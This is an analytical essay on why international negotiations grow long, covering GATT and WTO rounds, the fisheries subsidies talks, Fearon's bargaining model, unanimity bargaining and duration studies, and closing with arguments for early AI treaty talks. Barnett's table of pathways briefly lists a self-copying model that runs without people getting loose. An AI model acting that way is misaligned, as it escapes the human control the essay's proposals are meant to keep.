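Twenty-three countries concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947. Its members then cut tariffs (taxes on imports) in successive rounds of negotiations until the WTO replaced it in 1995. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, timed each round from start to completion. The table gives their figures and the subjects of each completed round, as listed in the WTO's *The GATT years*.

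| Round | Began | Ended | Participants | Length | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | Apr 1947 | Oct 1947 | 23 | 6 months | tariffs |
| Annecy | Apr 1949 | Aug 1949 | 13 | 4 months | tariffs |
| Torquay | Sept 1950 | Apr 1951 | 38 | 7 months | tariffs |
| Geneva II | Jan 1955 | May 1956 | 26 | 16 months | tariffs |
| Dillon | Sept 1960 | July 1962 | 26 | 22 months | tariffs |
| Kennedy | May 1964 | June 1967 | 62 | 37 months | tariffs, duties on goods sold abroad too cheaply |
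| Tokyo | Sept 1973 | Nov 1979 | 102 | 74 months | tariffs, other trade barriers, "framework" agreements |
| Uruguay | Sept 1986 | Apr 1994 | 123 | 91 months | the above, plus services, patents and copyright, farming, textiles, dispute settlement, creation of the WTO |
| Doha | Nov 2001 | – | 153 | unfinished (over 123 months by 2012) | farming, services, industrial goods, trade rules and others |

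Other counts differ, especially for the early rounds. The WTO dates the first tariff talks from December 1945, which would make the first round 22 months long instead of six. A table by the economists Will Martin and Patrick Messerlin, which Moser and Rose reproduce in a shorter article, lists the Dillon Round as 10 months long instead of 22. The last three completed rounds were the longest on any of these counts.

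The Doha Round has no official end date. Bearce and colleagues treat it as having effectively ended in December 2015, when a ministerial conference in Nairobi closed without agreeing to continue it. Some of its subjects remain on the WTO's agenda, but Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala told members on 30 November 2026 that none of these subjects had yet returned to substantive negotiations (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026).

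### Why the rounds grew longer

Moser and Rose write that the GATT rounds lengthened consistently as the number of participants grew. Their table shows this pattern only from the 1960s on. Torquay had the most participants of the first five rounds and took seven months, while the Dillon Round had twelve fewer and took three times as long. Better evidence comes from their study of 88 regional trade agreements, in which talks among more countries took longer.

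From the Kennedy Round onward, the agenda widened whenever the membership grew. Tariffs are numbers, so negotiators can trade one cut for another or apply a formula to all of them. Rules on services or patents affect domestic law, and governments have trouble measuring what a concession on services is worth.

Members also changed how they reached decisions. The WTO calls its approach to a round the single undertaking, which *The Doha Round in brief* sums up as "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Wolfe (2008) explains in *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO* that talks on all subjects proceed at the same time, none concludes until all do, and the results are supposed to take effect together. A government that dislikes the farming text can therefore hold up the text on services. Small delegations also struggle to follow so many parallel meetings, which slows everyone down.

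But the same rule can also make agreement possible. A government that loses on farming can point to gains elsewhere in the package, and the WTO credits this kind of exchange for the farm reforms in the Uruguay Round. Talks on one sector at a time have a mixed record. Negotiators failed to agree on maritime transport after two years of talks, but in 1997 they concluded agreements on telecommunications, information technology and financial services. Wolfe thinks those three successes are misleading because they finished work left over from the Uruguay Round. He points out that separate talks on farming and services began in 2000 and made no progress.

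Only eight rounds have been completed, and membership, agenda and decision rule changed at about the same times, so nobody can reliably say how much each contributed to the delay. Wolfe, who interviewed more than fifty senior officials and ambassadors, also finds it hard to say which was responsible. The Tokyo Round is a partial test of whether an all-or-nothing rule explains the delay. Its opening declaration included the phrase "one undertaking", but members chose which of several separate codes to sign, and many signed few or none. The round still took twice as long as the one before it, so talks can become very long without such a rule.

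A 2008 survey on the economics site VoxEU covers other explanations that fit the same dates. Negotiators may have settled the easy matters first and left the barriers that governments most wanted to keep. The end of the Cold War may have made rich countries less eager for global agreements. The survey also suggests that membership may matter less than it seems to, because a handful of rich countries led every negotiation until 2003, when Brazil, China, India and others formed a bloc. Messerlin adds that rounds now outlast the governments that start them, which delays them further.

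The later rounds also took longer partly because they achieved more. By Martin and Messerlin's figures, the Uruguay Round cut industrial tariffs by 38 percent and the Torquay Round by 4 percent, or 5 percent and 6 percent per year of negotiation. The figures for the first five rounds cover only the United States, and the same percentage cut is a smaller reduction when tariffs are already low. By this measure, trade negotiation has not slowed steadily since 1950, though the pace was 2.3 percent a year in Geneva II and 10.6 percent in the Kennedy Round. The first round was far faster than the rest, at 39 percent a year, when tariffs were very high and easy to cut.

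### Fisheries subsidies: one narrow issue under consensus

Talks with a small agenda can still stall when every member has a veto, as the fisheries talks did. Governments pay their fishing industries tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it for fuel and boats, which keeps fleets at sea that would otherwise lose money. Lee and Reinert (2025), in *The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*, trace the negotiations to 1999, when New Zealand, Norway and the United States proposed the subject. Ministers gave negotiators a mandate at Doha in November 2001. By 2007 the chair had a draft that would have banned eight kinds of subsidy, with exceptions, but the talks then stalled.

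World Trade Organization talks on fisheries subsidies revived after 2015, when the United Nations set a goal of ending harmful fishing subsidies by 2020. Ministers meeting in Buenos Aires in December 2017 could not agree and aimed for 2019 instead (International Institute for Sustainable Development, *WTO puts off agreement on fisheries subsidies*, 2017). They missed that date too, and the pandemic then forced them to cancel a conference planned for late 2021. They adopted an agreement on 17 June 2022, more than twenty years after the mandate to negotiate.

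After some developing countries objected, ministers dropped the most important part of the draft, a ban on subsidies that contribute to overfishing or to fleets larger than the fish stocks can support, along with language on general fuel subsidies. That allowed them to reach an agreement in 2022. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing badly depleted stocks (unless the government is taking steps to restore them), and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no organization manages. Lee and Reinert cite other scholars who expect the high-seas ban to matter little, because so little of the world's catch comes from there.

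Two thirds of the members then had to accept the agreement, which took until 15 September 2025. A WTO committee first reviewed governments' reports on 29 October 2026, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026), so it is too early to look for an effect on fish stocks. Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) reported that 42 members, which land almost a fifth of the world's sea catch, had still not ratified the agreement in November 2026.

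The fisheries talks took twenty years partly because, until the Doha Round broke down, members could not formally settle fisheries separately from farming and the rest of the package. The talks that resumed in 2016 took about six years. That is a better guide to how long a narrow issue takes under consensus, although those negotiators could build on fifteen years of drafts.

WTO members resumed work on the missing ban in 2023 and came close to adopting it twice in 2024, first at a ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi and then in Geneva that July. IISD's *The WTO and Fisheries Subsidies* reports that members were closer to consensus than ever before and that one large developing country was openly demanding bigger changes. A September 2026 SeafoodSource report, *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies*, identifies that country as India.

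Successive chairs had tried to win over developing countries by widening their exemptions. *Examining Key Steps in “Fish 2” negotiations* (Tipping and Irschlinger, 2026) traces the changes from draft to draft. In June 2022 the draft exempted developing countries' fishing in their own waters for seven years or until 2030. By November 2024 it offered ten years, a possible extension of four, and two more years without legal challenges. An exemption for poor, small-scale fishers had applied only within 12 or 24 nautical miles of the coast, but the later draft had no distance limit and let each government define who qualified. In return, the chairs tightened the rules for the largest subsidizers.

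The concessions did not win over India, which wants 25 years, according to a former government scientist. The United States used to support the draft but now objects to the concessions because it opposes any special treatment for developing countries. Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation, argues that the rules conflict with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

World Trade Organization (WTO) talks on reducing funding for overfishing stopped in the summer of 2025. Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026) reported that ministers promised in March 2026 to finish by mid-2028. Members spent the autumn exchanging ideas, and the chair, Ambassador Leslie Ramsammy of Guyana, hopes to start negotiating on a text early in 2027.

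They face an unusual deadline. Under Article 12, the 2022 agreement ends four years after its entry into force, on 15 September 2029, unless members adopt comprehensive rules by then or decide otherwise. The clause puts pressure on governments that value the 2022 agreement, but a government that dislikes both the agreement and the further rules can get rid of both by doing nothing. India ratified the agreement in the summer of 2026, so it now has something to lose if the agreement ends. Indonesia has not ratified it.

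### How climate and trade differ from arms control

In both climate and trade, negotiators reached agreement by reducing what every government had to accept at the same time. The Paris negotiators let each government choose its own target, and the fisheries negotiators left out their central ban. Both fields also have permanent institutions that keep meeting after a failure. Two years after the Copenhagen talks failed, the same parties adopted the mandate for Paris. It is therefore hard to say when a negotiation ended, because governments may add to a treaty later or resume talks that collapsed.

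Climate and trade negotiators also argue mostly about money. Governments dispute how much each country should pay or give up, and how much longer poor countries should have to adjust. Verification matters less than it did for chemical weapons or nuclear tests, because exporters soon notice a higher tariff and outsiders can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from its fuel use. China's resistance to outside checks complicated the Copenhagen talks, and the fisheries drafts cover reporting at length, but neither negotiation involved foreign inspectors at military sites.

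The biggest difference between climate and arms control agreements is how much harm a broken promise does. A country that misses its emissions target by a tenth leaves the others slightly worse off, and they can press it to do better at the next conference, but a country that hides a tenth of its nuclear warheads may put its rivals in danger before they find out. Governments can therefore accept a vague climate treaty and tighten it later, while in arms control they tend to insist on settling definitions and inspections before they give up a weapon that matters to them. Arms control does have the advantage that two governments can limit most of the world's nuclear warheads by themselves, whereas no two governments could limit most carbon dioxide emissions or fishing.

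## What makes negotiations long or short

Arms control talks have stalled over inspections, climate talks over money and trade talks over farming. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that governments face much the same problem in all three fields. They could write almost any agreement in several ways, and they disagree about which is best. They have to settle that before they can cooperate, and afterwards they have to keep one another from cheating. Much of the later research on negotiating time starts from Fearon's small mathematical model of these two steps.

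### Holding out for better terms

In the model, two states choose between two possible agreements. Both would rather have either agreement than none, but they prefer different ones. For example, the choice might be between a trade deal with a concession that one side wants and the same deal without it. In the first phase, each state waits for the other to give in, which game theorists call a war of attrition. Waiting hurts both states because they go without the benefits of cooperation. The phase ends when one state accepts the agreement it likes less.

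In the second phase, the states carry out the agreement. Fearon treats this phase as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Cheating takes some time to detect, but once a state detects it, cooperation ends for good. This prospect deters cheating if the states care enough about the future.

The discount rate measures how much less governments value a future benefit than the same benefit today. At a rate of 10 percent a year, a benefit a year from now counts for about a tenth less. The rate also includes the chance that an election or some other shock will end the agreement, so it is low when governments expect an agreement to last. Political scientists had long argued that a low rate makes cooperation easier, because governments that cheat have more to lose. Fearon agreed, but showed that a low rate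 also gives governments a reason to hold out for better terms.

Suppose, as in one of his examples, that each state loses 5 units a year without an agreement, gets 0 a year from the worse agreement and gets 1 a year from the better one. At a discount rate of 10 percent, an extra unit every year forever is worth 10 units today. A state that holds out loses 5 units a year for a chance to gain those 10, so it breaks even if its rival gives in at a rate of 0.5 a year. If the rival were more likely to give in, the state would keep waiting, and if the rival were less likely to, the state would give in at once. The standoff can therefore continue only if each side gives in at exactly that rate.

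Statisticians call this a hazard rate, meaning the chance that an event that has not yet happened will happen in the next short period, expressed here per year. The two states' hazard rates add up to 1 a year, so the average wait is one year and the chance of an agreement within the first year is 63 percent.

At a discount rate of 5 percent, the extra unit is worth 20 instead of 10. Each state will now hold out even when its rival is half as likely to give in, so the average wait doubles to two years.

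Enforcement, by contrast, gets easier as the discount rate falls. Fearon gives no figure for cheating in this example, so suppose that a side that cheats gains 50 units a year until the other side notices. Cooperation then ends, and the cheat loses 5 units a year forever. At a 10 percent discount rate, that loss is worth about 50 today, so cheating is worthwhile only if it can go undetected for about 11 months. At 5 percent, the loss is worth about 100, and the cheating would have to go undetected for almost two years.

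| Discount rate | Value today of the better terms | Average wait for an agreement | Chance of agreement within a year | How long cheating must stay hidden to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 6 months | 86% | 6 months |
| 10% | 10 | 1 year | 63% | 11 months |
| 5% | 20 | 2 years | 39% | 23 months |
| 2% | 50 | 5 years | 18% | 57 months |

The general formula for the average wait is:

average wait = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

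Here r is the discount rate, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement, and x and y are the first state's yearly benefits under the two agreements, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second state gets whatever remains of 1. An agreement is enforceable if, for each state,

r × (time to detect cheating) ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

where a is the yearly gain from cheating, c is that state's yearly loss without an agreement and z is its yearly benefit from this one.

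The first formula also implies that talks should be quick when the status quo hurts both sides or when the possible agreements are much alike. If each state lost only 1 a year without an agreement, instead of 5, the average wait at a 10 percent rate would rise from one year to five. If the agreements gave the first state 0.6 or 0.4, instead of 1 or 0, the wait would fall from one year to about ten weeks.

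Talks should also be quick when the gains from cooperation won't last, as when central banks act together to steady a currency. If the gains will end in two years, even a state that is sure to get better terms by holding out should wait less than four months for them, compared with almost two years for a permanent agreement.

These are the slowest outcomes the model allows. In others, one state may give in at the very start.

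### How far the model can be trusted

In Fearon's basic model, each state knows exactly how much the other loses without an agreement. In a second version, each state knows only its own loss, which is between 1 and 2 units a year. At a 10 percent discount rate, a state that loses 1.9 a year gives up after about six months, one that loses 1.5 after four years and one that loses 1.2 after eleven. Any state can claim to be under no pressure, so a state can prove it only by waiting. The state that loses less without an agreement gets its terms, and the average wait again grows as the discount rate falls.

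Fearon's model also assumes that only two agreements are possible, which is harder to defend because negotiators can usually split the difference. Fearon admits that bargaining theory gives no clear answer about what happens when they can. In models where states can make any offer and know each other's position, they normally agree at once, whatever the discount rate. If each side has private information, some models produce long standoffs and others almost none. Fearon defends his assumption by arguing that real talks often look like two sides waiting. He suggests that a government that has struggled to unite its own ministries behind one offer may be unable to produce another.

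His historical evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He argued that this gave the United States bargaining power, "and this is a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles was willing to pay for an arms race because he expected the Soviet Union to give in first.

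The political scientist Matthew Evangelista read the same period differently, concluding that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. If so, they were not holding out for better terms. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside because the government keeps refusing in either case.

Fearon's main prediction, that longer-lasting agreements take longer to negotiate, is even harder to test because nobody can observe a government's discount rate. He compares types of dispute instead. Governments argue for decades over borders, which they expect to be permanent, and agree quickly on joint statements about a hostage crisis. But most governments also care much more about borders than about joint statements, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of duration.

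The model also explains why some subjects never reach serious talks. If states think they couldn't detect cheating in time, they gain nothing by bargaining over terms. Fearon expects them to discuss verification, sign something vague or do nothing. A state may even sign readily because it doesn't intend to comply, which may partly explain why the Soviet Union agreed so quickly to ban biological weapons while it went on making them.

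Once verification is possible, negotiators argue mainly about terms. In SALT I, the main disputes were over which missiles to count and how many each side could keep. Histories of actual negotiations therefore tend to make bargaining over terms look like the main obstacle and fear of cheating a minor one, since they leave out the subjects on which fear of cheating was decisive.

Permanent institutions such as the WTO can both lengthen and shorten negotiations. Governments that expect to live under the rules for decades have more reason to fight over them. But past bargains also supply precedents that negotiators can settle on, and a government that wrecks a round of talks may be blamed for damaging the institution. Fearon does not say which effect is larger.

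### Why a veto slows talks

When more than two states negotiate, one that holds out risks the others going ahead without it. Fearon notes that this risk works like a higher discount rate and discourages holding out. During the talks leading to the Single European Act of 1986, for example, France and Germany raised the prospect of their own free trade area whenever negotiations with Britain stalled. A consensus rule removes this pressure.

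*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models three or more delegations dividing a fixed gain. At the start of each round, every delegation can announce the least it will accept, as a minister might by making a public promise at home. Each promise has the same chance of binding the delegation for that round. Otherwise the delegation finds a loophole, such as new evidence that gives it an excuse to settle for less. One delegation, picked at random, then proposes a division, and the others vote. If the proposal fails, they start another round, and the delay makes the gain worth a little less.

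Under majority rule, the proposer needs only some of the votes, so it seeks them from the delegations that demand the least. It leaves out any delegation that has promised its public a large share. To avoid being left out, delegations lower their demands until none is large, and the first proposal passes. Miettinen and Vanberg proved that this happens under every rule short of unanimity, including one that requires every vote but one.

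Under unanimity nobody can be left out, and a large demand becomes a gamble that the other delegations' promises will fail. Take three delegations whose promises bind half the time, and suppose that each round of delay reduces the gain's value by a tenth. In the most aggressive equilibrium (a set of strategies that no delegation would gain by changing alone), each demands about 45 percent of the total. They can reach a deal only if at least two of the three promises fail, which has a probability of one half. The talks therefore last two rounds on average. For n delegations whose promises bind with probability p, the formula is:

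chance of agreement in each round = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × [1 + (n − 1)p]

If p is one half, the chance is 50 percent with three delegations, 19 percent with five and about 1 percent with ten. Ten delegations would need 93 rounds on average.

The delegations can sometimes do better. Three of them could each demand exactly a third and settle at once, but Miettinen and Vanberg found that this works only if promises bind at least 63 percent of the time. When promises often fail, each delegation is tempted to ask for more than its share and collect what the others give up. The required percentage rises with the number of delegations, so large groups find it harder to avoid delay. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2020), an earlier version of the work, adds that long gaps between rounds can make the losses worse. That matters for bodies such as the WTO, whose ministers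 normally meet only every two years.

The model probably overstates how well majority rule would work between states. With three delegations and the same one-tenth loss from delay, the proposer takes 70 percent, one partner gets 30 percent and the third delegation gets nothing. A parliament can impose such a result on the losers, but a government that loses a vote on a treaty can decline to join. The landmine ban was still worth having without the objectors, but a limit on AI training would accomplish little without the United States or China, so either could block it in practice, whatever the voting rule.

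Laboratory experiments support part of the theory. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, had groups bargain under majority rule and under unanimity. Under unanimity, individuals rejected more offers and groups took longer to agree. In a second experiment, Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that larger groups took longer under both rules. Contrary to their expectation, unanimity did not add more delay in large groups than in small ones. The model predicts no delay under majority rule, so group size seems to slow agreement in some way the model leaves out.

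Delay can also be worthwhile. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2022) studies groups dividing a gain that may grow if they wait. In theory, a majority may accept a small gain too soon because its members fear being left out of a later deal, while a group that needs unanimity waits when waiting is worthwhile. The laboratory results supported this, although people under majority rule shared the gain more equally than predicted.

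### What the trade data show

Statistical studies can compare many more negotiations than a historian can. Most use trade agreements, which are numerous and fairly similar. The simplest is Moser and Rose's study of 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news archives for the day governments announced that talks would begin and the day they announced a deal. The average gap was 28 months.

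They then estimated a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method in medical research for studying how long patients survive. In this case "survival" means that the talks are still going on:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the hazard rate of talks still running at time t. The baseline h₀(t) can rise or fall over time in any way. Each x is a feature of the negotiation, such as the number of parties, and its β measures how strongly that feature raises or lowers the hazard rate.

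Negotiations with more parties tend to take longer. In the study's model, the natural logarithm of the number of parties has a coefficient of −0.642, which means that doubling the parties cuts the hazard rate, the rate at which unfinished negotiations conclude, by 36 percent (with a margin of error from about 24 to 46 percent). Going from two parties to ten cuts it by 64 percent. If the hazard rate stayed constant over time, a negotiation that would have taken 28 months would take about 44 with twice as many parties.

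Talks between countries in different regions concluded at about half the rate of talks within one region (coefficient −0.687, hazard ratio 0.50). Richer countries and countries that traded more finished sooner. How much the partners already exported to one another made no measurable difference.

These figures don't reliably show how much slower talks become when a large group grows, for example from twenty members to forty. Many regional agreements have just two parties, so the result may mainly reflect the difference between two-party talks and larger ones. When Moser and Rose accounted for both the number of parties and whether there were only two, neither effect was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

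In *Seal the Deal?* (2016), Lechner and Wüthrich measured how long 198 trade negotiations since 1990 took from start to signature. The median was about 21 months, and the mean was 30 months because a few talks took much longer. The shortest, between India and Sri Lanka, took 26 days. They list the longest, between Australia and South Korea, at almost 14 years, although the two governments did not launch formal talks until 2009 and signed in 2014. They used the earliest start date they found in news reports, so some of their longest cases may include years in which nobody was negotiating.

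The researchers focused on the agenda, checking each agreement for 152 possible commitments and counting how many went beyond what the parties had promised in earlier trade agreements. Democracies finished sooner than autocracies when few commitments were new. When 10 percent of the commitments are new, the model predicts 789 days for a fairly democratic group and 985 for a less democratic one. This advantage shrank as the share of new commitments rose, most clearly for services, investment, intellectual property and technical standards, all of which affect domestic law. An agreement on testing AI models would probably involve at least technical standards and companies' intellectual property.

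Lechner and Wüthrich report that the advantage disappears at 19 percent new commitments, a level that about 35 percent of their agreements exceed. But by their coefficients, the estimated advantage falls to zero only at about 33 percent, so 19 percent is presumably where it becomes too small to distinguish from chance. The interaction behind the finding is also only weakly significant.

They also estimated that each additional member lengthened talks by about 2 percent. Moser and Rose likewise found that larger groups are slower. Studies disagree, however, about whether better government speeds up talks. *Cheap Talk* (Baccini 2014) argued that countries with little corruption and reliable courts give their partners better information, and found that they negotiated trade agreements faster. Lechner and Wüthrich found that countries with a stronger rule of law took longer. Baccini looked only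 at agreements between rich and developing countries and judged each pair by its weaker member, while Lechner and Wüthrich included all kinds of pairs and groups and used averages. If choices like these can reverse a result, a finding that only one study supports deserves little weight.

### Who proposes, and for how long

Trade negotiations may also be a poor guide to security negotiations, and fewer studies cover subjects other than trade. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) introduced a dataset of 170 multilateral agreements from several fields, recording how long each took to negotiate, how many states negotiated it and who made the first proposal. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) then used 168 agreements to test what affects the length of talks. When an international organization made the first proposal,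 talks on security took longer, but talks on other subjects took less time.

One possible explanation is that organizations prepare negotiations well on technical subjects, where governments welcome their expertise. On security, an organization may take up an idea because no powerful government wants to. As Bennett's treaties suggest, a proposal without a powerful sponsor probably starts at a disadvantage. The organization's involvement would then be a sign of the difficulty rather than a cause of it, and asking a government to read out the same proposal would not speed up the talks. Forecasters have since used Simonelli's data to estimate how long a treaty on AI might take.

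*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2014) is the most direct test of Fearon's idea. If states hold out because an agreement will bind them for a long time, they should settle sooner when it has an end date. In the paper's random sample of agreements on different subjects, those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date or an otherwise short expected life. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff concluded that negotiators can choose between a quicker agreement and a potentially more durable one.

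The arms control treaties give this mixed support. New START had a ten-year term and was negotiated quickly, while the Chemical Weapons Convention has no end date and was negotiated slowly. But START I was negotiated slowly despite its fifteen-year term, and the Outer Space Treaty was negotiated quickly although it has no end date. With so few treaties, the difficulty of the subject can easily outweigh any effect of the end date.

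Lechner and Wüthrich found that trade agreements with more escape clauses, which let a country suspend its obligations in hard times, took less time to negotiate, though strict conditions on using the clauses made talks longer. The shorter talks also fit Fearon's theory badly. Escape clauses can help an agreement survive, and by his reasoning a more durable agreement should give states more reason to hold out for better terms. Perhaps the clauses matter more because a government that can suspend a commitment loses less from a bad bargain, and so has less reason to fight over the exact terms.

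### The talks missing from the data

Almost all these studies start from a list of agreements, so they leave out talks that collapsed or are still going on. Moser and Rose used agreements that governments had signed and reported to the WTO, and Lechner and Wüthrich measured up to the date of signature. The averages therefore show only how long successful talks took. A government about to start negotiating doesn't know whether its talks will succeed, so it needs an estimate that also covers talks that failed or haven't finished.

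Counting only negotiations that ended in agreement can make the average wait look much too short. Imagine ten negotiations, seven of which end in agreement after two years each, while the other three are still going after ten. The average for the seven agreements is two years. But the ten negotiations have taken 44 years in total, or 6.3 years of talks for each agreement. If the chance of success were the same in every year, 6.3 years would be the best estimate of the average wait. It would still be too low if the three remaining negotiations had no real chance of success.

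A short study period makes the bias worse. In a sample that ends in 2009, talks that began in 2005 can appear only if they finished within about four years. Talks that began the same year but took longer are missing, even if they later succeeded.

The Cox model can handle unfinished talks by recording that each has lasted at least a certain time, as medical researchers do for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. These cases are hard to find, because governments announce when talks begin but seldom when they give up. Baccini's data include 84 negotiations but only 70 signed agreements, which suggests that about one in six had not produced an agreement by the end of his study period. He limited the study to agreements between rich and developing countries because so many dates for other agreements were missing. He could not find dates for about 40 percent of trade agreements signed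 after 2000, and about 90 percent of the gaps involved small, poor countries.

Leaving out failed negotiations can also distort the estimated effect of each influence. If large groups fail more often than small ones, a sample of successes contains only the large groups that managed to agree. Moser and Rose's 36 percent would then be too low an estimate of how much a larger group slows talks. The effect of ambitious agendas may be underestimated too, because governments that found the new commitments too hard may have walked away or dropped them before signing.

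Governments also don't enter talks at random. Lechner and Wüthrich found that countries whose earlier trade agreements resembled each other were more likely to start negotiating. Among those that did start, the resemblance had no clear effect on how long the talks took. They corrected for this selection by also modeling which countries began talks, which few other studies have done. Their correction doesn't cover talks that began and then failed.

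### Design choices are not experiments

Negotiators' reasons for choosing an agreement's terms may also affect how long they take to negotiate it. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that governments use end dates more when they are unsure how an agreement will turn out. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* adds that existing laws and institutions influence whether an agreement has an end date. Agreements with and without end dates therefore differ in other ways too, and some of those differences probably affect how long negotiations take.

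The twofold difference could be biased in either direction. If governments put end dates on modest agreements that would have been quick anyway, it exaggerates the effect of an end date. If they use end dates for uncertain and difficult subjects, the true effect could be larger. To find out which is true, researchers would need cases in which something unrelated to the difficulty of the talks decided whether an agreement had an end date, and such cases are rare.

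An end date is still worth trying for an agreement on AI. Fearon's model gives a reason to expect that it would shorten negotiations, the one cross-field comparison also suggests this, and governments would need to revise computation thresholds every year or two anyway. But it probably wouldn't halve the negotiating time. A government that refuses any inspections of its data centers is unlikely to accept them just because they would end after five years.

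The evidence is stronger that talks with more parties take longer. This result holds across studies with different samples and methods, which probably understate the effect because they leave out failed negotiations. Negotiators can act on this by starting with a small group, but only if it includes the states the agreement needs.

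## How delay removes options

The typical arms control agreement took about two and a half years to negotiate, and its terms had to suit the world as it was when the talks ended. People who want AI talks to begin soon argue that the longer governments wait, the fewer designs for an agreement will work and the less time there will be to compare them. Some designs depend on facts that are changing, such as how few factories can make AI chips. Negotiators also need time to try designs and discard them, as the Partial Test Ban's negotiators did when they gave up on banning all nuclear tests.

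Suppose that negotiators have four designs, which will stay workable for two, four, seven and twelve years, and that talks take three years. If the talks start now, three of the designs will still work when the agreement is signed. If they start in five years, only one will, and the negotiators will have no alternative if a government rejects it.

The campaigner Miotti (2026) writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that within a few years the resources needed to build an AI far more capable than humans might become too small to monitor. Allen, in *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence*, makes the milder claim that governments will find it easier to agree on rules for military AI before armed forces have fielded these systems and built plans around them.

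### Barnett's fifteen pathways

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization whose researchers have called for a halt to the most advanced AI development. He examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide to, and leaves aside whether they should.

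He has in mind the kind of agreement set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft he helped write. States would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory onward, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. People could keep using existing AI systems.

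Barnett describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to make such an agreement work. The table sorts them by his four groups and by how easily he thinks governments could undo each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware tracking | States stop trusting the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | – |
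| Erosion of training limits | – | Developers learn to train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | – | – | A developer builds one; its weights become public; a model that can run and copy itself without people gets loose |
| Political feasibility | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; more countries matter, or the US and China go to war | – |

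Governments have to be able to find AI chips in order to monitor them. A few factories now make nearly all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centers. If enough chips pass to owners whom no government has on record, states can't rule out that their rivals have a large secret stock. Barnett expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold.

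A training limit also works only if training a dangerous model takes a lot of computation. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed, and nobody can unlearn them. Governments could restrict research on algorithms, but they would have to check that other governments were doing the same. Restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

Barnett calls a model dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe or help to build another that could. He rates everything in this group as almost impossible to reverse, because a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A government that deleted every copy of a model could not prove to a rival that it had done so.

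Political obstacles can do lasting harm, though they look less serious by comparison because governments can change their minds about inspections or enforcement. By Barnett's account, eight of the other fourteen pathways could lead directly to someone building a dangerous model, and refusing inspections is one of the eight. Admitting inspectors later won't undo whatever a distrustful rival built in the meantime.

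The ratings are Barnett's own judgments, and he attaches no probabilities to them. He recommends five steps that he thinks would keep the option of restraint open at fairly small cost:

- Track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.
- Control exports of chipmaking equipment, so that production stays concentrated.
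- Pay for research on monitoring chips, which he says needs to advance beyond prototypes.
- Require AI developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and protect employees who speak out.
- Have the United States and China exchange information, such as the locations of their main data centers.

None of these steps would limit AI development directly. Barnett doesn't estimate how much of a burden they would be, and some seem light mainly by comparison with a halt. Export controls reduce equipment makers' sales, and a company that can only rent chips depends on the chips' owners.

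### A training limit after four years of talks

Barnett cites estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An agreement that aims to hold ability at a fixed level has to lower its threshold at the same rate:

threshold after t years = starting threshold / gᵗ

Here g is the factor by which the required compute falls each year. Over a four-year negotiation, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of g⁴, which is 81 at the low end (g = 3) and about 13 million at the high end (g = 60).

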